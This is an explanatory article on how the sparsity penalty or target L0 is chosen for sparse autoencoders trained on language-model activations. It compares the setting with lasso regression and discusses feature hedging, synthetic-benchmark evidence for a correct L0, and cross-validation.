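# How to choose the sparsity penalty in sparse autoencoders

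## What does the sparsity penalty do, and how is it chosen today?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, most often a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. An SAE rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers usually control how many directions it uses with a sparsity penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes each active direction. To set the penalty, they usually train several SAEs with different values and pick one by eye.

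Statisticians face this problem in penalized regression, where a similar penalty controls how many variables enter a model. They tune it with cross-validation, regularization paths, stability selection, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and description length. Whether any of these methods would work for SAEs depends on how closely an SAE matches a penalized regression.

### Activation vectors, superposition and the SAE

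Individual coordinates of an activation vector are hard to interpret because one coordinate often responds to many unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has coordinates by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as only a few features are active at once. For example, the activation vector for the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *Sparse but Wrong*). This explanation is an approximation, since researchers have also found concepts that a model represents in a circle, which no single direction captures.

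An SAE tries to recover the directions from the sums. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, with d coordinates, and z is a list of m numbers, most of them zero. Each of the m hidden units is called a latent, and each column of the matrix W_dec is one latent's decoder direction. The columns form the dictionary, and m is the SAE's width. The function σ turns weak or negative inputs into zeros, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. A latent is part of the SAE, while a feature is part of the model under study. Researchers hope that latents match features, but the equations don't guarantee it.

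Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty λ times S(z), which measures how non-sparse the code z is. Without the second term, an SAE with twice as many latents as coordinates could copy x exactly by assigning each coordinate one latent for its positive values and one for its negative values, and the latents would be no easier to interpret than the coordinates.

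### How each type of SAE sets its sparsity

The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the number of latents active on a token (or, for a whole SAE, the average number over tokens). Gradient descent cannot minimize L0 directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, making the gradient zero. The early language-model SAEs therefore penalized the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' values, and used the ReLU function for σ, which sets negative inputs to zero.

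The L1 norm is an awkward substitute because, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead*, it penalizes the size of each latent's value as well as whether the latent is active. The penalty can also fall without the latents becoming any sparser. Halving all the latents' values and doubling the lengths of the decoder directions halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, people training sparse autoencoders either fix every decoder direction at length one or multiply each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction before summing.

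The JumpReLU SAE, which the same paper introduced, penalizes the number of active latents directly. Each latent has its own threshold. The encoder's raw output for that latent passes through unchanged if it is above the threshold and is set to zero if it is below. The loss adds λ for every active latent. To get a usable gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues differentiate the expected loss over the whole data distribution, which changes smoothly with the threshold. They estimate this derivative from the tokens whose raw output falls in a narrow window around the threshold. If a latent that is only just active reduces squared error by more than λ on average, training lowers its threshold so that it fires more often. If it reduces the error by less than λ, training raises the threshold. So λ is the amount by which one more active latent must reduce squared error to be worth including. A later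 variant from Anthropic, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, replaces each latent's contribution to the count with a hyperbolic tangent, which rises smoothly from zero and levels off near one when the latent is clearly active.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the idea for images, keeping only the k highest hidden activations of an autoencoder. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied it to language models. Its SAEs compute all m raw latents, keep the k largest, set the others to zero, and are trained on reconstruction error alone. Every token, whether a comma or a surname, therefore keeps the same number of latents.

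BatchTopK relaxes this by fixing only the average number of active latents per token at k. As described in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it pools all B × m raw latents from a batch of B tokens, keeps the kB largest, and zeroes the rest. One token may have 20 active latents and another 80. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches selects the latents instead, because a model in use does not always see a full batch. BatchTopK also allows a fractional k, such as 1.8, which is useful in experiments on synthetic data.

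These mechanisms can be combined. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds two sparsity regularizers to TopK in SAEs for vision models, so users have to set both a penalty and k.

### Choosing λ and choosing k are one decision

With a penalty, the trainer sets a coefficient λ and finds out afterwards how many latents are active. TopK lets the trainer set that number directly, which makes the penalty implicit. The two are interchangeable in a small example. Suppose four decoder directions are at right angles to each other and an activation vector contains them with strengths 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. Dropping a latent adds the square of its strength to the squared reconstruction error, so under a penalty of λ per active latent, a latent stays in only if its squared strength exceeds λ. Any λ between 1 and 4 keeps the first two latents, as k = 2 does, and a λ of 0.5 keeps the first three, as k = 3 does.

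Over many tokens, TopK matches a penalty less closely, because a penalty lets the number of active latents vary from token to token and TopK does not. BatchTopK comes closer to a penalty. But as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe, anyone who trains an SAE has to choose a target L0, whichever design they use.

Setting k is more convenient than tuning λ. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to find texts on which two language models perform differently, uses a batch-wise top-k because it fixes the average L0 directly, while an L1 penalty only approximates it. With k set to 50 and 3,000 latents, this avoids searching for the λ that yields an L0 of 50, but it doesn't explain why L0 should be 50.

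A penalty can also target a specific number of active latents, much like k. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained JumpReLU SAEs with the sparsity loss λ(L0/L0_target − 1)², which is zero when the number of active latents, L0, equals the target. Here L0_target sets the desired sparsity, and λ controls how strictly training holds to it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach on the Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, with λ fixed at 1.0 and a target of 80 or 160 active latents.

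Values of λ are also hard to compare between studies because they depend on the scale of the activations. If the activations double in scale, the squared error quadruples but the L1 norm only doubles, so λ has to double to keep the same balance. With a penalty on the number of active features (L0), λ has to quadruple. Layers of the same model can differ in scale by more than a factor of two. We therefore can't tell which SAE is sparser from a λ of 0.001 in one paper and 5.0 in another. L0 doesn't depend on the activations' scale, so it is the better number to report.

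### The lasso, and where the comparison holds

The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. Given n observations of a response y and of p predictors, collected in a matrix X, it finds the coefficients β that minimize

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ|β_j|

The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The ones left over are the support.

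If an SAE's dictionary is fixed, the best code z for a single token under an L1 penalty minimizes ‖(x − b_dec) − W_dec z‖² + λ Σ z_i, with every z_i at or above zero. This is a lasso with non-negative coefficients, in which the coordinates of the activation vector serve as the observations. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained L1 SAEs on the language model Qwen2.5-7B to study spatial reasoning, and the sizes below come from their paper, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*.

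| Lasso | SAE with a fixed dictionary | Size in An and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Response y | One token's activation vector, minus b_dec | one vector per token |
| n observations | d coordinates | 3,584 |
| p predictors | m decoder directions | 114,688 |
| Coefficients β | Latent values z | 114,688 per token |
| Support | Active latents | about 219 to 301 on average |

There are 32 candidate predictors for every observation, too many for ordinary regression. The lasso can still work if only a few of them have nonzero true coefficients and the predictors are not too similar. The superposition hypothesis is that both conditions roughly hold.

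The comparison fails in several ways, though, most seriously because an SAE also learns its dictionary. The predictors in a regression are data, such as blood pressure, and stay the same when the analyst changes λ. Each new λ in an SAE requires a new training run, which produces a new set of directions. Latent 512 in one run has no particular relation to latent 512 in the next, so we can't track a coefficient across penalties without first matching the latents between runs.

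A lasso solver searches for the best code for each token, accounting for how the predictors overlap. An SAE's encoder approximates this code in a single pass, with one matrix multiplication followed by σ. When two decoder directions are similar, both latents may fire where a solver would have used one. The encoder therefore causes some of the errors in an SAE's support, and no value of λ will remove them.

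A regression also has a response separate from its inputs, such as blood pressure, so it can be tested on how well it predicts that response in new patients. An SAE has only x, which is both input and target. Good reconstruction of new activations shows that the code has kept most of the information in them, but it is much weaker evidence that the latents correspond to anything the model represents.

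Finally, "sample size" can mean two things. Each token supplies d coordinates for estimating its own code, but the dictionary is fitted to all the tokens together, and the number of tokens varies widely between studies. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens, while An and colleagues had between 300,000 and 420,000 per language to fit two matrices of about 411 million weights each. A statistical formula that uses a sample size n is ambiguous until n is defined as one or the other. The number of coordinates is a poor choice because the coordinates are not independent measurements.

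### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect that statisticians have long known from the lasso. Suppose an activation vector contains exactly 2 units of some latent's direction, the direction has length one, and λ is 1. The best value for the latent is the z that minimizes

(2 − z)² + z

The derivative, −2(2 − z) + 1, is zero at z = 1.5. The correct value, z = 2, would give a perfect reconstruction but a penalty of 2. At z = 1.5 the error is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.5, for a lower total of 1.75. An L1 penalty subtracts λ/2 from each active latent and sets any latent weaker than λ/2 to zero. This is exact when the directions are at right angles.

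A penalty on the number of active latents does not cause this shrinkage. The penalty is 1 however strongly the latent is active, so the minimum is at z = 2, where the total loss is 1, compared with 4 if the latent is inactive. JumpReLU SAEs with this penalty avoid the bias, as do TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, which have no penalty. The smooth variant of JumpReLU nearly avoids it, because its penalty is almost flat for strong latents. Avoiding shrinkage is a common reason for choosing one of these designs. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, gives it as the reason for using TopK.

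Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a second source of shrinkage, which comes from ReLU and not from the penalty. An encoder's raw output for a latent is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent, but the low values are sometimes positive, and ReLU lets these through as false positives. Training can remove them by lowering the latent's offset until they fall below zero, but this lowers the genuine activations by the same amount. A threshold removes the false positives without changing the genuine activations. L0 therefore means slightly different things in different designs, since the count in a ReLU SAE may include latents that are barely active.

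### Three goals that can call for different penalties

With L1, a single number, λ, controls both how many latents are active and how much their values shrink, so the best λ depends on whether the goal is accurate prediction or the right set of active latents (the support). Take two latents with directions at right angles. The first is really present, with strength 2. The second is absent, but noise in the activation vector makes it look present with strength 0.4. The penalty reduces each value by λ/2, stopping at zero. Until the second latent reaches zero, the squared error in predicting the noise-free activation is (λ/2)² from the real latent plus (0.4 − λ/2)² from the spurious one. This error is lowest at λ = 0.4, where the spurious latent is still active with a value of 0.2. Recovering the right support takes a λ of at least 0.8, which raises the squared error from 0.08 to at least 0.16.

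So the penalty that gives the best predictions lets in false latents, even with a correct dictionary and a perfect solver. Penalizing the number of active latents removes the conflict in this example, because any λ between 0.16 and 4 drops the spurious latent and leaves the real one at 2. In real activations, however, genuine features can be weaker than the noise, and then no threshold separates real latents from spurious ones.

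Recovering the right dictionary is a different goal from identifying which features are active on each token or reconstructing the input accurately. If half the tokens in a dataset contain one feature and half contain three, a TopK SAE with k = 2 gets the set of active features wrong on every token, even if all its decoder directions are correct. An SAE can also reconstruct its inputs accurately using directions that each blend several features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that training at too low an L0 causes this.

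Which goal matters depends on how the SAE is used. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires knowing which features were active on those tokens (the support). Steering requires the right decoder direction, while the SAE's choice of active latents on other tokens hardly matters. For example, He et al. made Qwen3 models refuse requests by adding a multiple of one latent's decoder direction to the activations. Papers that train SAEs seldom say which of these goals their penalty is meant to serve. They mostly measure the first goal, prediction, because doing so requires no knowledge of the true features.

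### Current practice

The standard tool is a plot of reconstruction fidelity against sparsity. To make one, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the language model Gemma 2 9B, using different values of λ (or of k, for TopK), and plotted each SAE's fidelity against its average L0. Their main measure of fidelity is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. They also measured the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses, which is the complement of explained variance. The points for each design form a curve, and the design with the better curve gives more fidelity for the same L0.

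The plot was made to compare designs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso dispute even that use. Reconstruction nearly always improves with more active latents, so choosing a setting by fidelity alone would mean picking the least sparse SAE. To choose a sparser one, the trainer must decide how much extra error to accept in exchange for fewer active latents, and the plot doesn't show how much is acceptable. People look for a bend in the curve or use round numbers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for example, used the SAEs with an L0 nearest to 20, 75 and 150 in their study with human raters.

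Four papers from the first half of 2026 give a fair idea of how others choose the sparsity level. The most thorough sweep is in *AudioSAE*, published in February, for which Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on the speech models Whisper and HuBERT. They tried k at 25, 50, 75, 100 and 200, at two widths and across all layers, and compared reconstruction error, L0 and the proportion of latents that ever fire. They chose k = 50 with the smaller width as the best compromise, taking memory use into account, and used it for all their later experiments. This is a reasonable judgement from plots, but someone who cared less about memory or more about fidelity could have chosen k = 100 from the same results.

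In March, An and colleagues chose an L1 penalty of 0.001 after a validation sweep over 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.005. They do not say in their appendix which score they used to choose. Their results show that λ controls sparsity only loosely. With the same λ, the SAEs for one task averaged 288 active latents on English text and 220 on Arabic. An and colleagues also compare which latents matter in each language, and some of the difference they find could come from this gap in L0.

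*Multilingual Steering by Design* (May 2026) lists a single coefficient of 5.0 for all its JumpReLU SAEs, which cover several layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The study compares SAEs trained on English with SAEs trained on 21 languages. Keeping every setting the same is reasonable in such a comparison, but matching the two groups on L0 would have been a tighter control, because SAEs with the same λ can have different L0s, as the English and Arabic figures show.

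In a June paper, He and colleagues tried targets of 80 and 160 active latents on their smallest model. Going from 80 to 160 made little difference to explained variance but generally improved the result of the substitution test. A trainer would therefore see a reason to use the extra latents only by looking at the substitution test.

People making such judgements have tended to choose a low L0. In a quick survey, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 of public SAEs that appear both in SAELens, a widely used training library, and on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, leaving out those for which SAELens listed no L0. Most of the values were below 100, including many for large models. By contrast, they estimated that the right L0 for one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a fairly small model, is around 200 to 250. People may prefer a low L0 because a token with 50 active latents is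 quicker to read than one with 250. If this preference has led them to the wrong setting, they could not have detected it from a sweep that measures only reconstruction error and L0, because the error keeps falling as L0 rises, both below and above the right value.

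## Is there a correct number of active latents?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the number of active latents (L0) should equal the number of features that are really active on an average token, and that an SAE trained at any other L0 learns wrong directions. Most people who train SAEs treat L0 as a compromise between accuracy and readability. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, a low L0 also changes what the latents mean.

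Their main evidence comes from synthetic data, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. They generate activation vectors by adding up known feature directions, so they can check every decoder direction against the feature it should match. The true L0 is the average number of features active per sample.

### Experiments with known features

The smallest experiment has five orthogonal features. Each is active on 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are independent of one another. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 recovers all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained one at an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct dictionary to rule out a bad initialization as the cause of any errors. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive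 component of feature 0, but no component of each other.

When the correlation was reversed to −0.4, the same latents gained a negative component of feature 0, and when there was no correlation, they gained none. The mixing grew as L0 fell further below 2, and under 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. In a language model, where a typical feature is probably correlated with many others, this mixing would contaminate nearly every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter because the two rarely occur together.

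Their larger experiment has 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovers the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent is a mixture of features, and the latents for the most frequent features are the worst affected. At an L0 of 18, some latents are mixtures, but many are still correct.

Setting L0 too high is the safer mistake in these experiments. With only 5 active latents for about 11 active features, a correct dictionary must leave out about six features per sample, and the SAE can reduce the resulting error by tilting the latents it does use towards the features it leaves out. With 18 active latents, the correct dictionary can still reconstruct every sample exactly by leaving the spare latents at zero, so the loss doesn't penalise it, but other dictionaries can also reconstruct the samples well, so the loss doesn't push training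 towards the correct one. The experiments contain no noise, though, and in real activations the spare latents might fit noise.

### Why training prefers the wrong dictionary

In the 50-feature experiment, the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 has a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE given the true features and held to the same L0 has an error of 4.88. Training minimizes this error, and the trained SAE achieves a lower value even though its dictionary is wrong.

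SAE designs are usually compared by their reconstruction at equal L0. When that L0 is below the true L0, a method that recovered the features perfectly would reconstruct worse than one that mixed them, so the comparison would favor the wrong method.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger synthetic benchmark, shows that the problem isn't limited to small examples. Its activations are generated from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features and a true L0 of 34. Of the five SAE designs tested, the matching pursuit SAE, which picks its active latents one at a time, was the best at reconstruction but poor at recovering the features. Packing the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, improved its reconstruction but worsened its match to the true features.

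An example with two features shows why mixing helps. Suppose the features f₁ and f₂ are orthogonal unit vectors, and each has strength 1 when active. Only f₁ is active on 40% of samples, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per sample. It has no biases, and its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. The latent l with the largest projection onto the sample x therefore fires, and the squared error is ‖x‖² − (l·x)².

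If the two latents are f₁ and f₂, the SAE reconstructs f₁ perfectly when f₁ is active alone. When both features are active, it misses one of them, which gives an error of 1. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Now replace the first latent with a mixture of 0.6 f₁ and 0.4 f₂, rescaled to length one by dividing by √0.52. It fires on both kinds of sample:

- When f₁ is alone, the error is 1 − 0.36/0.52 ≈ 0.308.
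- When both are active, the error is 2 − 1/0.52 ≈ 0.077.

The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.154, well under half the loss of the correct dictionary. The mixture makes a small error on every sample where f₁ is active, which adds up to less loss than a large error on half of them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the second latent fixed at f₂ in this example. If it can move too, the loss falls to zero with an L0 of 1, even though the true L0 is 1.2. Since f₂ never appears without f₁, one latent along f₁ and another along f₁ + f₂ reconstruct every sample exactly. The second latent then represents a combination of features.

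Their general theorem covers any number of features at right angles, in a TopK SAE with no offsets and a shared encoder and decoder. Start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent i slightly towards another feature, replacing f_i with f_i + ε f_j (rescaled to length one). The tilt matters most on samples where latent i fires and feature j is active but latent j fails to make the top k. If the two features have strengths m_i and m_j, the squared error on such a sample is

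(m_i ε − m_j)² / (1 + ε²)

When features i and j are both present but latent j is inactive, the slope of the error at ε = 0 is −2 m_i m_j, so a small tilt reduces the error in proportion to ε. On all other samples, the tilt either has no effect or adds an error proportional to ε². With both strengths at 1 and a tilt of 0.1, the error falls by about 0.2 on a sample where latent j is wrongly inactive and rises by about 0.01 on a sample where feature j is absent. If samples of the first kind occur, a small enough tilt therefore reduces the average error. This means the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss, and gradient descent will move away from it.

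### What the theorem doesn't explain

The theorem shows that too few latents cause mixing. It applies whenever some samples have more than k active features, which can easily happen even when k equals the true L0, the average number of active features per sample. If the five features in the first experiment were all independent, 32% of samples would have three or more active, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 would also mix features. BatchTopK can avoid this by using more latents on samples with more active features. The support for setting k to the true L0 therefore comes from the BatchTopK experiments, not the theorem.

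The proof also doesn't explain negative mixing. It relies on samples where both features are active, so m_i and m_j are both positive, the slope −2 m_i m_j is always negative, and only a positive tilt reduces the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the direction reverses for anti-correlated features, which matches their experiments but doesn't follow from the proof, because anti-correlation makes such samples rarer without changing the sign of the slope. By the same reasoning, independent features should mix positively whenever one crowds out the other, but they didn't mix in the five-feature experiment.

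The likely explanation is the decoder offset b_dec, which the theorem leaves out. In an earlier paper, *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on two features. When the features were independent, the latent matched the first feature exactly, and the offset contained the second with a strength of 0.2, the share of samples on which that feature was active. The SAE was adding the average amount of the second feature to every reconstruction.

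Once the offset supplies the average, a latent can only help by correcting departures from it. If features have strength 1, the slope for tilting the first latent towards the second feature becomes

−2 P(f₁) [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂)]

where P(f₂ | f₁) is the probability that f₂ is active given that f₁ is. For independent features this is zero. For positively correlated features it favours a positive tilt, and for anti-correlated features a negative one. In the anti-correlated experiment, f₂ was active on 10% of samples with f₁ and 20% of samples without it, or 17.5% overall. The offset would add 0.175 of f₂ to every sample, which is too much when f₁ is present, and a negative component in the latent for f₁ takes some of it away. Chanin and colleagues found such a negative component. This calculation gives the right sign in all of these experiments, but it covers only one latent. A full proof would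 also have to deal with competition between latents.

### The best L0 depends on the width

Chanin and colleagues call this kind of mixing feature hedging. In their experiments it happened because the dictionary had too few latents, and an SAE with two latents recovered both correlated features. A stronger sparsity penalty helped only in some cases. Raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed positive mixing between correlated features, because a latent with a component of a second feature fires slightly more often and so incurs a larger penalty. It had no effect on negative mixing, or on mixing between features in a hierarchy, where the second is active only when the first is, because in those cases the mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often.

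SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, so some hedging is likely at any sparsity. To measure it, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. When they added a single latent to one SAE, the new latent came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose decoder direction lost the largest component along the new one responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

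On Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell steeply as the SAE's width rose from 128 to 65,536, though it never reached zero. Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 had a much smaller effect, with somewhat more hedging at very low L0. This suggests that width matters more than L0, but the measure is better at detecting hedging caused by width. It adds new latents to the SAE, which reveals mixing with features that previously had no latent. In the 50-feature experiment, the mixed features each already had a latent, so adding new ones might not reveal the mixing.

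The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on their 50 features, expecting the SAEs to learn the 25 most frequent features, of which 7.6 are active on average. The SAEs trained near an L0 of 7.6 did have the cleanest latents and the least overlap between decoder directions, but even these latents contained some of the features that the SAE had no room for. On the same data, the best L0 was 7.6 for 25 latents and 11 for 50.

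In the larger benchmark, where SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, no L0 between 15 and 45 recovered the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature and scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects). The best average score was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labelled examples. They describe an L0 of 25 as good for most of the SAEs, which is below the true L0 of 34, as expected for a narrow dictionary. Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision, so the best L0 for data of this kind depends on whether missed features or false detections matter more.

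It would be convenient if the best L0 simply rose with width, but results from a real model suggest that it may not. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs of different widths on GPT-2 Small, all with the same sparsity penalty. Seven of them gave these results:

| Width | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
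| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |

With one sparsity penalty, L0 rises at first and then falls slightly as the dictionary gets wider, while the error keeps falling. Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. They found that some latents in the larger SAE carry information that the smaller one lacks, and adding them raises L0. Others are more specific versions of latents that the smaller SAE already has, and swapping them in lowers L0 on average, because fewer of them are needed per token. The L0s that one penalty produces aren't necessarily the best ones, but they show that a wider dictionary can describe more with about the same number of active latents.

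A single L0 also hides differences between latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs. Mixed latents should project onto many unrelated activations, spreading the projections widely around zero. At an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group of very strong projections had appeared. They suspect that 750 is too low for some latents and too high for others. BatchTopK can't fix this because it applies one threshold to all latents. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which may be why it did better at high L0 in their tests.

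### Are there features to count?

There is a true L0 only if a model has a definite set of features. Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs can find one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. In their example, a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe a blue square using "blue" and "square", while one with nine can have a latent for every combination, including "blue square". Both descriptions are accurate, but the first uses two active latents and the second uses one. A sparsity penalty favours the second if the SAE is wide enough.

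Something similar seems to happen in practice. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts identified the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so they may not fully account for many of the latents.

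The synthetic experiments can't resolve this objection, because their designers decide what counts as a feature. If the data consisted of coloured shapes, designers who counted each colour and each shape as a feature would report a true L0 of 2, while those who counted each combination as a feature would report 1, even though the SAE's input activations would be identical.

When a language model represents a concept along a curved surface, called a manifold, two SAE training runs can produce different dictionaries without either being wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies such concepts, including days, years and colours. The days of the week, for example, form a circle. An SAE can describe the circle equally well with any two perpendicular axes in its plane, or cover it with many latents that each respond to a short stretch of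 it.

This rules out a single correct dictionary for such concepts, but there may still be a best number of active latents. Bhalla and colleagues generated data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained TopK SAEs on it with different values of k. A small, fixed group of latents described each manifold best when k was near 4. At lower k, the SAE split each manifold among unrelated groups of latents. At higher k, it spread each manifold over many redundant latents, an effect they call dilution.

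Bhalla and colleagues also found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs with L0s of 64, 128 and 256. Too high a k caused dilution in the synthetic data, so these SAEs could be insufficiently sparse, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most public SAEs are too sparse. The evidence is too thin to settle this, because Bhalla and colleagues average over designs and don't identify an L0 at which the Llama SAEs avoid dilution. But an L0 that suits features with a single direction may well be wrong for features that span several dimensions.

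*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) takes this further with a mathematical model of how sparsity affects the representation of complex behaviour. It assumes that when a language model reasons, its activation vector is the sum of a cue, such as the direction for the word "wait", and a component of overall size b spread at random over many other directions. The SAE has a perfect dictionary and an L1 penalty. As with the shrinkage described earlier, the penalty removes any coefficient smaller than λ/2. The cue remains because it lies in one direction, but the other component is spread so thinly that most of its coefficients fall below the cutoff.

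If the random part covers n directions, the expected squared size of what survives is at most

b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

With b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cutoff is 0.2. The bound is about 48% of the original squared size for 25 directions, about 5% for 100, and under 0.01% for 400. A cue of strength 1 shrinks only to 0.8, however many other directions there are. A penalty that is harmless for a simple concept can therefore erase a complex one.

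Ma and colleagues present this theory as motivation for their experiments, not as a model of how SAEs train. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected latents that were more active on reasoning text than on other text. Inserting a few associated words into unrelated text activated 45% to 90% of these latents. This result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the cause. To test that, they would need to train SAEs at several values of L0 and see whether the less sparse ones do better.

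### What "correct" can mean without a known answer

If sparse data determine a unique set of features, "correct" has a clear meaning even when nobody knows the features in advance. Mathematicians have tried to establish when this happens. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions under which the data identify the smallest set of features that could have produced them, including a limit on how many features can be active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE's best solution recovers the true features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no sample has more than one active feature.

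Language models probably don't meet the strictest of these conditions. A classical result, which Bhalla and colleagues also use, guarantees a unique sparse code with k active directions if the largest cosine similarity between any two directions is below 1/(2k − 1). For k = 200, near the L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for Gemma 2 2B, the limit is 0.0025. That model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, eight times the limit. This is a worst-case guarantee, so recovery may still be possible without it, and some weaker results allow many more active features. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet the conditions for a unique code.

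Experiments on synthetic data can't establish the correct number of active latents for a language model, because making the data realistic requires knowing how many features the model has and how they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this about their benchmark, and add that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to include. The experiments are most useful for showing what can go wrong, since there is little reason to expect SAEs to succeed on a language model if they fail on data that fit their assumptions exactly.

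For a real model, it is more reasonable to ask whether an L0 is too low or too high for a particular layer, width and use. An L0 is too low if raising it removes detectable mixing, for example if latents become better at picking out labelled concepts. In the layers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, that ability peaked at an L0 of around 200. A suitable L0 may be a range rather than a single number, and it may differ between someone who wants simple directions for steering and someone studying a concept that fills several dimensions.

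Evidence for a correct L0 must come from something other than reconstruction error, because mixing correlated features lowers that error when L0 is too low. Agreement between training runs is not enough by itself either. The loss pushes every run towards mixing the same correlated features, so several runs could learn the same wrong dictionary. Runs could also learn different dictionaries for a curved concept without any of them being wrong.

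## Can cross-validation choose the penalty?

Cross-validation is the usual way to choose the lasso's penalty. The analyst sets aside part of the data, fits the lasso to the rest at several penalties, and keeps the penalty whose fit best predicts the part set aside. Holding out tokens in the same way for an SAE nearly always favors the least sparse setting, because the SAE receives each held-out activation vector in full before reconstructing it. Hiding some coordinates of each vector would be a fairer test.

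### How cross-validation works for the lasso

Suppose the data are n patients, each with a response y_i and a list of predictors x_i, and the analyst has a list of candidate penalties. Five-fold cross-validation has four steps:

1. Split the patients at random into five groups of about equal size.
2. For each candidate λ, fit the lasso to four of the groups and predict the responses in the fifth.
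3. Repeat until each group has been left out once, and add up the squared errors.
4. Choose the λ with the smallest total and refit the lasso to all the patients.

With K groups, the chosen penalty minimizes

Σ_k Σ_{i in group k} (y_i − x_i·β̂_{−k}(λ))²

where β̂_{−k}(λ) is the set of coefficients fitted without group k. If λ is too small, the lasso fits noise in four groups that doesn't recur in the fifth. If λ is too large, it drops or shrinks variables that matter. The error is therefore usually lowest somewhere in between.

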